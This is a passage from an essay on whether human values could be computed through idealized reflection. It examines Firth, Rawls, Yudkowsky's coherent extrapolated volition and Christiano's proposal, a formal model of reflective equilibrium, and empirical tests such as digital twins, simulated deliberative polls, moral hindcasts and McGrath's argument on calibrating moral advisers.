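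Any such computation needs a starting group of people, information to give them, a procedure for reflection, a stopping point and an output. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every nonmoral fact, imagines all of them vividly, and is impartial, calm and consistent.

In reflective equilibrium, a person starts with the moral judgments she already holds, looks for principles that account for them, and revises both until they fit together. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the method to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference. John Rawls named it and brought it into ethics.

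*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) asks what goal people should give an extremely powerful AI. It proposes whatever humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In its simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B.

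Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a goal mathematically. According to the essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, he proposed taking a mathematical model of one human brain, describing an environment in which it reflects for centuries, and using whatever utility function it comes up with. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is. Christiano did not think this solved the problem of controlling AI, but he called it the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

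| | Who reflects | Information | Procedure | Stopping point | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | an imaginary observer | all nonmoral facts | reacts to an act | none needed | approval or disapproval |
| Rawls | a real person | moral theories and arguments | adjusts judgments and principles | when they fit | judgments and principles |
| Yudkowsky | everyone alive | whatever they would learn | a model of how people would grow | not fixed | wishes on which people would agree |
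| Christiano | a model of one brain | whatever it can find out | whatever it chooses to do | when it answers | a utility function |

### Two views of what makes an answer correct

Rawls gave examples of two kinds of procedure. If people make a series of fair bets, any resulting distribution of the money is fair, because there is no separate standard for who should have won. In a criminal trial, the correct verdict depends on whether the defendant committed the crime, so a jury can convict an innocent person even if everyone follows the rules.

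Values might be like the winnings, in that the right values are whatever the procedure produces. Verification is then most of the task, because the computer's answer can't be wrong if it carried out the procedure correctly. If values are instead like the defendant's guilt, the procedure is a way of finding facts that don't depend on it. Validation is also needed in that case, since a perfectly executed procedure can miss the facts.

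Yudkowsky leans toward the first view. He would take the answer he reached after growing in these ways and "call it the right answer". But he considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only allow or stop it. A judge could be useful on either view because she might notice a programming mistake. But if she stopped a correctly computed outcome because it was horrible, she would be relying on a standard other than the procedure.

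Even if values are like the winnings, somebody has to defend the choice of procedure. People accept the result of a fair bet because they agreed to the rules, but nobody has agreed to the rules of idealized reflection. Running a procedure can't justify choosing it, because two different procedures might each yield the result that it is the right one to use. Yudkowsky would let his procedure rewrite itself if people would want that. He admits that different starting versions might settle on different final ones, each best by its own criterion. He says he would not mind as long as people ended up in a "Nice Place to Live", but that again requires some way to judge the place.

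### Seven sentences and a score

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned reflective equilibrium into a small computation to show that the method can be made precise. They did not set out to compute anyone's values, but their model is small enough that we can see exactly what repetition, certificates and formal proof would each add.

The model has seven sentences, their negations, and fixed rules about which sentences imply which. Beisbart and colleagues give the sentences no meaning, but one could read them as claims about lying and happiness:

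| | Possible reading | Implies |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | Lying is always wrong. | s3, s4, s5, not s6 |
| s2 | The right act is always the one that makes people happiest. | s5, s6, s7, not s4 |
| s3 | It is wrong to lie about your age. | |
| s4 | It is wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings. | |
| s5 | It is wrong to lie to get a widow's savings. | |
| s6 | It is right to lie to hide a refugee. | |
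| s7 | The rich should give away most of their money. | |

A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of principles, which can be any sentences in the model. The computation searches for the commitments and theory that together have the highest score.

Part of the score is for account, or how well the theory matches the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs one penalty point, and each consequence of the theory that the person does not accept costs 0.3. Another part is for faithfulness to her starting commitments, and each one that she drops or reverses costs a point. With p penalty points, the score for account or faithfulness is

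$$1 - \left(\frac{p}{7}\right)^2.$$

Systematicity is higher when a theory has few principles with many consequences. A theory with k principles that settles m sentences scores 1 − ((k − 1)/m)², so a theory with one principle always scores 1. The overall score is 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

Suppose a person starts out accepting s2, s3, s4 and s5. These conflict, because the happiness rule (s2) allows lies that spare a friend's feelings. In the best result, the rule against lying (s1) is her only principle and she accepts everything that follows from it. She gives up the happiness rule and denies that it is right to lie to hide a refugee. Account and systematicity are perfect, and faithfulness is 1 − (1/7)² = 48/49 because she reversed one starting commitment. The overall score is 1 − 0.10/49, or about 0.998.

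Beisbart and colleagues also model how a person reflects. She picks the best theory for her current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. They prove that the process always stops, because there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments and every change raises the score.

### Checking the best answer

A programmer could easily repeat this computation by writing a second program from the published formulas and trying every pair of a set of commitments and a theory. The person can accept, deny or leave open each of the seven sentences, which gives $3^7 = 2{,}187$ sets of commitments. There are at most as many theories, so there are fewer than five million pairs to try.

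The result also has a certificate that takes only a minute to check. If the person keeps all four starting commitments, no consistent theory can imply both s2 and s4, so account is at most 48/49 and the overall score is at most 1 − 0.35/49. If she gives up any of them, faithfulness is at most 48/49 and the overall score is at most 1 − 0.10/49. The result above reaches the second limit, which is the higher one, so no other pair can score higher. This argument would also be easy to formalize in a proof assistant.

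A larger model with 40 sentences would have about 12 billion billion possible sets of commitments, and trying them all at a billion a second would take some 385 years. A solver would instead have to prove that no better pair exists and record the steps, as in the Pythagorean triples problem.

But these checks can't tell anyone which weights to use. Suppose we exchange the weights for account and faithfulness:

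| | Account | Faithfulness | Score with the original weights | Score with the weights exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up the happiness rule | 1 | 48/49 | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Keep it | 48/49 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

In the best result with the new weights, the person accepts both the happiness rule and the rule against lying, although they contradict each other. Beisbart and colleagues require a reflective equilibrium to be consistent as well as optimal, so by their definition there is none here. The certificate for this result is the same argument with the two weights exchanged, and a proof checker would accept either version.

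Small changes to the weights don't matter here, since the happiness rule is dropped whenever account has more weight than faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method, the topic or the person reflecting should determine the weights.

Some starting points have more than one best answer. A person who begins by accepting s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7 can end up with either the rule against lying or the happiness rule as her only principle, because the scores are equal and the model picks one at random. The two sets of final commitments share only one sentence, that it is wrong to lie to get a widow's savings, so two correct programs could give nearly opposite answers. If she had begun by denying s6 instead, there would have been no tie, and she would have ended up with the rule against lying.

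The specification also has to define the correct output as either the best pair or the pair at which the reflection stops. Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random sets of starting commitments and found that the reflection reached a best pair in 95 percent of cases. When they instead varied the weights at random in their original examples, it did so in 88 percent. In the remaining cases, the person stops at a pair that she can't improve by changing only her theory or only her commitments, even though a better pair exists.

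In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model and three variants with many more settings. The results depended so heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about which variant performs best. They published their data and code, so anyone can repeat the tests.

They also discuss replacements for the measure of systematicity, which gives a perfect score to a theory consisting only of s7, even though s7 implies nothing else in the model. The rule against lying, which settles six sentences, gets the same score. If faithfulness had no weight, a person could get a perfect overall score by giving up every commitment except s7. A second program would reproduce this flaw, so somebody has to notice that the formula gives high scores to the wrong theories.

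The model also leaves out much of what people hope to gain from reflection. The list of sentences is fixed, so the person can never think of a new principle or case.

### When nobody can run the reflection

Simulating centuries of human thought would take vastly more computing than this model. Suppose simulating one brain takes $10^{17}$ operations a second, though estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. A machine that does $10^{18}$ operations a second could simulate 500 years of one person's reflection in 50 years. Doing the same for eight billion people would take 400 billion years. The machine would also have to simulate the powerful computers in Christiano's imaginary environment.

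A machine would therefore have to estimate how the reflection would end. Yudkowsky expected this, and in one of his examples the machine is 99 percent confident that a perfect calculation would show between 78 and 82 percent of people agreeing on some proposition. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a world as how good a person would judge it to be after idealized reflection. An AI would then choose the action with the highest expected value, without carrying out the reflection.

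An estimate of a computation that nobody can run may still be very reliable. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's definition to the number of primes below

$$2^{2^{100}}.$$

Nobody can count these primes or even write their number down, because it has nearly 400 billion billion billion digits. But mathematicians can use the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out, to prove that about one in $8.8 \times 10^{29}$ of the numbers below this limit is prime and that the error in this figure is tiny. The estimate doesn't help determine whether the number of primes is odd or even, though.

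Nobody has a comparable theorem about human reflection, or knows which moral questions are like the size of the number and which are like whether it is odd or even. A second program could repeat the machine's estimate, and a cryptographic proof could show that the estimating program ran as written. Neither would show that people would have reached the estimated conclusion, because the reflection never took place and there is no record of it to check.

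Yudkowsky wanted the machine to detect when it can't tell what people would want on reflection. He used "spread" for how unpredictable the outcome of reflection is and "muddle" for how far a person's wishes contradict each other. If both are too high, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. This is a sensible precaution, but the machine has to estimate the spread with the same model of people it uses to predict the outcome. If the model treats people as more predictable than they are, the machine will give a narrow range around a wrong answer.

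People could still examine the reasons for the machine's estimate. This works well for Fred, since people can easily see that he would change his mind if shown the diamond. Yudkowsky calls this a short "distance", because Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would first need long education and argument. At a long distance, he would find the conclusion incomprehensible. The further the reflection goes, the less able anyone today is to judge the machine's argument.

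### A specification the size of a brain

People who can't read the Flyspeck proof can still read the statement it proves, which takes one line plus half a page to define its terms. A formal version of Christiano's definition would have to include the model of a brain. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so storing even one byte for each would take about 100 terabytes. That is half the size of the Pythagorean triples proof, but it would be part of the statement people are supposed to read.

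The statement could be much shorter if it referred to a file containing a scan of the person's brain. Someone would then have to show that the scan is accurate and records everything relevant to how she thinks. No proof assistant can show this, because it is a question about the person, not the file.

Yudkowsky's definition is short and readable but far from formal. He calls its phrases "poetic" and explains them with examples. He says that a strong, clear wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60 percent, but he gives no formula for the strength of a wish. Two programmers working from his essay would surely write different programs. Comparing their results might reveal where the definition is vague, but not which program had interpreted it correctly.

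Formal proof could establish, for example, that a procedure always stops, or that its output stays the same if any two people trade places in the input, so that nobody counts for more than anyone else. But a program that ignores its input and always answers "do nothing" also has both properties. Checking for them can rule out some bad procedures, but it doesn't show that a procedure captures what people would value.

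### Whether full information leads to one answer

Even with a perfect specification and a machine powerful enough to run it, there might be no single answer to find. Norlin (1995) describes the kind of theory at issue, which equates a person's good, roughly, with what she would wish for her own life if she completely understood, and could vividly imagine, the different lives open to her.

In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel questioned whether anyone could have this understanding. Some lives depend on not knowing about others. In his example, an Amish person does not know what other options society offers, and someone who does know can't experience his life from the inside as he does. A machine could erase her memory before each new life and restore all her memories at the end, but she would still have to compare the lives from one point of view, and there may not be a neutral one. Murphy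 (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a similar problem about choices that change who we are. A person who chooses a religious life will come to value different things than she would in a secular one. If her idealized self keeps her present personality, it may never fully appreciate some of these lives. If it changes enough to appreciate them all, she can reasonably ask why its wishes should count as hers. According to Murphy, Rosati concludes that such wishes would lack authority over her.

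These objections also create a practical problem for programmers. A machine that shows someone ten lives, one after another, can show them in 3,628,800 different orders. If the order affects what she ends up wanting, then "what she would want if fully informed" does not have a single answer. A certificate could show that the machine computed the result correctly for one particular order, but the choice of that order might have decided the result.

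One reply is to run many orders and keep only the conclusions they share. The order may well affect whether a person would rather spend her life in a monastery or a business, but it is hard to believe that it affects her wish to avoid lifelong agony. Yudkowsky's proposal similarly acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. He also suggests requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, which makes sense if people can recognize a terrible outcome more reliably than they can rank good ones.

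Another reply is to make the ideal adviser less remote. Peter Railton proposed that something is good for a person if her fully informed self would want her to want it. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) argues that this self could reasonably recommend only desires that the person could rationally come to have. The recommendations would therefore depend on what her informed self could reliably explain to her. This helps with Rosati's worry about authority, but it rules out conclusions that are right but beyond her ability to understand. It also doesn't ensure a single answer, since a person might rationally come to accept either of two conflicting desires.

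Agreement between people is harder still. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated communities in which every member was certain to reach an equilibrium of her own, but still found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. Real people can persuade each other in ways that simple simulated agents can't, so this does not show that humanity would fail to agree. But a machine that reported only what everyone would agree on might have very little to report, even if it made no mistakes.

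## Computed values: what could take the place of observation

Scientists could check Hansen's forecast of cooling after the Pinatubo eruption because they could measure what happened. Idealized reflection never happens, so nobody can compare its outcome with a machine's prediction. People can still test the machine on related questions that have answers: what someone thinks today, how a few days of discussion change people's minds, how moral opinion changed in the past, and whether slavery is wrong. A machine that failed these tests would deserve little trust, but it is harder to say how much trust a machine that passed them would deserve.

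### Predicting what a person thinks today

A prediction of how people would change their minds has to start from what they think now. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can predict particular people's opinions. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for roughly two hours each. The model then received a person's interview and survey answers, and predicted how that person had answered other questions from the General Social Survey, which covers topics such as politics, religion and family.

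No prediction can be perfect, because people don't always agree with themselves. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answer 79.5 percent of the time. Park and colleagues use this as a benchmark. The first version of their study reported 85 percent for the model's accuracy divided by people's own consistency, a figure that *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still cites. In the 2026 revision, which uses a newer model, the same division gives 92 percent:

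| Source of the answer | Matches the person's answer | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The 92 percent is less impressive than it sounds, since giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75 percent. The model closed 13.5 of the 20.2 points between the most common answer and people's own consistency, or about two-thirds, which is a fairer measure and still impressive.

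The model did much worse at predicting how participants behaved in games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.29 on average, slightly more than the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everyone. People's interview answers about fairness may not reveal how they act when being fair costs them money.

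Park and two of his coauthors have since founded a company that develops such simulations, so other teams' findings matter. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used people's answers to more than 500 questions to build a "digital twin" of each person, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. The twins were 74.8 percent accurate, compared with 73.4 percent for a model that had no information about the person. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was about 0.20, which accounts for only 4 percent of the differences between people, and newer models did no better.

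The topics may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The General Social Survey's questions are familiar, while many of Peng's were new. Morris, Leff and Enns report a similar pattern for whole populations in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* Their simulation came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on less familiar questions. They work with a survey company, which has an interest in the result. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns, based on personality tests, that a model can have a low average error because it predicts nearly average scores for everybody.

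Even a perfect score would show only that the machine can predict the views people would start reflecting from. Some mismatches are also hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues found that the twins tended to give the right answer to factual questions that the real people got wrong. They count this as a distortion, which is correct if the aim is to predict today's answers. But idealized reflection is supposed to correct people's factual mistakes, so a developer could present the same mismatch as showing what people would think if they were better informed. Testing that claim requires informing real people and seeing what they then think.

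### Three days of reflection

James Fishkin developed deliberative polls in the 1980s to find out what a representative group of people would think about an issue if they had time to study it. The participants answer a survey, read balanced material, question experts, discuss the issue in small groups and answer the survey again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), substantial shifts in the average opinion are not uncommon.

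In 2017 South Korea held such a poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce it with six language models. For each model they created 498 simulated participants from real survey records, giving each one a real person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. These agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favor of finishing the reactors, among those who took a side:

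| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |
| Range of all six models | 28.7–89.0 | 34.0–63.3 | 30.6–49.1 |

The real panel favored finishing the reactors throughout, but the simulated panels all ended up against it. A prediction that the starting share would not change would have been off by 2.2 points, while the best of the six simulations was off by about 10.

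In related experiments, Jang and colleagues had agents argue alone, without seeing anyone else's contributions. The results were within nine points of those from debates, although the debates looked convincing, with agents exchanging reasons, responding to each other and often changing sides. The agents were also sensitive to labels, switching sides 81 to 93 percent of the time when an argument against their position was labeled as their own previous statement.

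When Jang and colleagues asked the six models directly what the Korean panel had recommended, all answered correctly. A machine could therefore pass this kind of test from memory, without simulating any reflection. A convincing test would use a poll that had not yet taken place, with the prediction published in advance, as Hansen's was.

This simulation could have been better. The agents had five facts about each person instead of a two-hour interview, and they read short summaries, while the real panel had a three-day session with experts. Combining Park's interviews with a deliberative poll would be an obvious thing to try, but nobody seems to have done it yet.

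Such a test should also follow individuals. The Korean average does not show how much opinions moved. About 36 percent of the panel had no opinion at the start, and only about 3 percent had none at the end. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examined three large deliberative polls and found that participants changed places relative to one another rather than all moving in the same direction. If ten people switch from yes to no and ten others from no to yes, the average stays the same, and a machine that predicted no change would appear to be right.

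A deliberative poll is the closest available test because it observes real people as they reflect. If a machine could predict how each participant's views would change, across many polls on different topics, it would have shown some understanding of how information and argument change minds. But a poll lasts three days, and 500 years of reflection is about 60,000 times as long. A weekend of discussion is too short to test predictions about anything that changes slowly, such as a person's character or her basic idea of a good life, just as the haze from Pinatubo cleared too soon to test how a climate model handles the deep ocean.

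### Hindcasts of moral change

Historical texts allow tests over longer periods. In a moral hindcast, a machine would receive only texts written before some date and have to predict how moral opinion changed afterwards. Researchers can measure such changes at least roughly. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020), for example, uses historical texts to trace changing moral attitudes toward slavery and democracy.

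Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built a test of this kind. They trained language models on texts from the 13th to the 21st century to stand in for the people of each century. An algorithm receives these models' opinions one century at a time and has to produce values close to those of later centuries. To compare values, Qiu and colleagues summarize the answers to 5,104 questions in 19 numbers.

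However, all of the stand-ins were built from Llama 3, which Meta had trained on modern text. The model for the 16th century thus contained modern opinions about slavery and religious freedom before it was trained on any 16th-century text. If an algorithm then predicts later values correctly, it may only be picking up what was already in the stand-in.

Training a model from scratch on old texts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931. An early version still named Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936, and a larger one could give details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. The filter had missed some documents that had the wrong date or contained a modern introduction. Modern software for transcribing old pages can also insert modern facts. Modern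 introductions are especially bad for a moral hindcast, because the editor of an old defense of slavery is likely to explain why the author was wrong.

A model trained on text up to 1930 also doesn't represent everyone who lived before then. *Chronologic* (2026) found that talkie, one such model, tends to sound too modern when asked to write like someone from a particular decade of the 19th century, probably because publishers printed more books in later decades. Enslaved people wrote few of those books, and their opinions about slavery presumably differed from their owners'.

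It is also easy to give a machine too much credit for a correct hindcast. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked language models about past economic growth, giving them only a date. Models trained on text from before the outcomes could not have learned the answers from it, but they still scored up to 0.64 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. General expectations about dates and eras were enough to produce these scores. Similarly, a program that always predicted "more people will get more rights" would do quite well on the years from 1800 to 2000 without any model of moral reasoning. A hindcast should therefore have to do better than that program, rather than just better than chance.

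Nobody seems to have run a moral hindcast free of these problems. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) has people discuss moral questions with talkie, but the aim is to see whether this changes their belief that morality has declined, not to forecast anything.

Even a perfect hindcast would be open to the objection that moral change is not always improvement. In 1907 Indiana became the first US state to pass a law for sterilizing people against their will, and about 30 other states followed. If a machine given only texts from before 1907 had predicted this, it would have been right about what people came to accept, but few people today would want it to choose their values because of that. Qiu and colleagues call closeness to later centuries a "measure of progress", which assumes that people in later centuries were right.

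Wars, propaganda and economic interests also change people's minds over the course of history, and idealized reflection is supposed to leave these influences out. A successful hindcast would show that a machine can predict how societies change over a century or more. That is a much longer period than a deliberative poll covers, but historical change is less like reflection than the deliberation in a poll is.

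### Cases that people regard as settled

The claim that slavery is wrong is about as settled as a moral claim can be. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) tests a language model's moral judgments against statements it treats as agreed, such as that nobody should be held in slavery. If a procedure for computing values gave the result that slavery is right, almost everyone would reject the procedure rather than change their view of slavery, just as the ice-age test counted against CESM2.

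Passing this test is much weaker evidence than failing it. The developers know the answer in advance, and the answer is in any modern training data, so a pass is like a climate model's fit to the observations used to tune it. A harder test would give the machine the opinions of people in a slaveholding society and check whether they came to reject slavery when it simulated their reflection. If they did, and no modern material had leaked in, the machine would have predicted a change that nearly everybody regards as an improvement.

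But settled cases can't help people choose between procedures that agree on them. In the seven-sentence model of Beisbart and colleagues, the rule against lying and the happiness rule both imply that it is wrong to lie to get a widow's savings, but they disagree about lying to hide a refugee. More cases like the widow's would not help settle the refugee's. People would mainly want computed values for open questions, such as how much animal suffering matters, which have no agreed answer to test against.

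### Whether anyone can calibrate a moral adviser

A weather forecaster who announces a 70 percent chance of rain on 100 days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of them. Anyone can count the wet days without knowing meteorology. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that people can't check a moral expert this way, because they have no independent access to the right answers.

The argument is part of a puzzle that McGrath (2011) raises in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* for people who believe in objective moral facts. If there are such facts, some people are presumably better than others at finding them, and everyone else should defer to those people. But as *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* notes, deferring to experts is normal in many fields and suspicious in morality. The lack of a way to calibrate moral experts would help explain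 the difference.

Suppose Ann wants to know how reliable a moral adviser is. She asks ten yes-or-no questions, and all ten answers match her own. Ben disagrees with Ann about four of the questions, so he gives the same adviser a score of 60 percent. They can't settle the matter by observation. Each has only measured how far the adviser agrees with them, and if they already knew the right answers, they wouldn't need the adviser. Cholbi makes the related point that what counts as a moral expert depends on which moral theory is correct.

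If a machine that computes values confirms what people already believe, they will give it a high score but learn little from it. If its results imply that they are badly mistaken about something, they can't tell from its score whether they or the machine made the mistake.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that people do have data in their considered judgments, the ones they make when they are calm, informed and have nothing to gain. These judgments can be wrong, but so can scientific observations. In the 1990s, satellite data seemed to show that the lower atmosphere was hardly warming, contrary to the models. Scientists then found errors in the data, some of them caused by the satellites slowly losing height, and the corrected data showed clear warming. Without an error-free thermometer to compare the satellites with, they made progress by adjusting data and theory to each other,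 much as Rawls recommends for ethics.

This reply works against the strongest reading of McGrath's argument. Ann and Ben disagree about four questions but agree about six, and an adviser who got all six wrong would fail by both their standards. In *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, Williamson (2022) argues that if there are any moral truths, people know some of them, and can do so even if moral properties have no measurable effects. If so, people may well know that slavery is wrong, and they can use that knowledge to reject an adviser without an independent instrument.

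But considered judgments are worse data than temperatures. Satellites, weather balloons and ground thermometers work in different ways, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in the others. People who grow up in the same society often share moral errors, as climate models share theirs, and a million of them may agree for the same bad reason. *Moral Skepticism for Routledge Companion* (2014) mentions the worry that moral views reflect private interest, culture or biology rather than moral facts. Feeling sure of a judgment doesn't show that it is right, since, as *Epistemology Moral* (2014) points out, people who disagree may feel equally sure.

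McGrath herself doubted, in a 2010 article with Thomas Kelly, that reflective equilibrium is enough. Someone who starts out firmly convinced that people ought to kill at random now and then could bring all his judgments and principles into agreement with this conviction, and his view would still be unreasonable. A method that adjusts judgments to one another needs to start from some that are roughly right.

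McGrath's argument therefore seems to hold for disputed questions but not for settled ones. That is a problem for computed values, because a track record on questions where people agree is poor evidence about questions where they don't. The satellite dispute ended because other instruments could measure the same air, whereas the only further check on a disputed moral question is more people's judgments.

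### Whether anything could play the part of physics

Climate forecasts for 2100 also go beyond the conditions the models have been tested in, but they can rely on physical laws. A prediction of what people would value after centuries of reflection would be more trustworthy if it had a similar basis. The obvious candidates are consistency, impartiality and what psychologists know about how people change their minds.

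Consistency is the least controversial candidate. If reflection goes well, people presumably stop believing things that contradict each other. But many positions are consistent. There are 128 ways to accept or deny all seven sentences in the small model about lying and happiness, and 36 of them are consistent. With hundreds of real moral questions, the number of consistent positions would be astronomical, and some would defend slavery. Consistency also doesn't determine which of two conflicting beliefs a person will give up. The conservation of energy is far more informative, because scientists can use it to calculate how much a given amount of heat will warm a given amount of air.

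Impartiality rules out more, including most defenses of slavery, if it means that nobody counts for less because of who they are. But impartial people can still disagree. Suppose one policy gives each of 100 people 10 extra years of healthy life, and another gives 20 extra years to 60 of them and nothing to the other 40. The first policy produces 1,000 years in total and the second 1,200. Someone who wants the largest total will choose the second, and someone who cares most about those who get least will choose the first. Neither favors any particular person, since both would make the same choice if any two people traded places. Impartiality also doesn't determine whether animals or people who are not yet born should count. It is itself a moral standard, and some people reject it in part, for instance because they think parents should put their own children first.

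Psychology is more like physics in that it makes claims about what happens, which experiments can test. It may well help predict the result of a three-day discussion. But psychologists have studied people for a lifetime at most, and nobody has observed a person who has reflected for 200 years. A machine trained on such data might keep pulling people's simulated opinions back toward those of today, just as the weather networks drifted back toward the climate of their training data. We would have no record of such long reflection to check it against.

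Psychologists also describe the influences that idealized reflection might have to remove. *Beyond Polarization* found that the support people voiced in a discussion strongly predicted how opinions changed, even more so when they gave good reasons. People may change their opinions partly because they learn from others and partly because they go along with the group. A psychologist could perhaps measure how much each contributes, but somebody would still have to decide whether a person who follows her group is reflecting well or badly.
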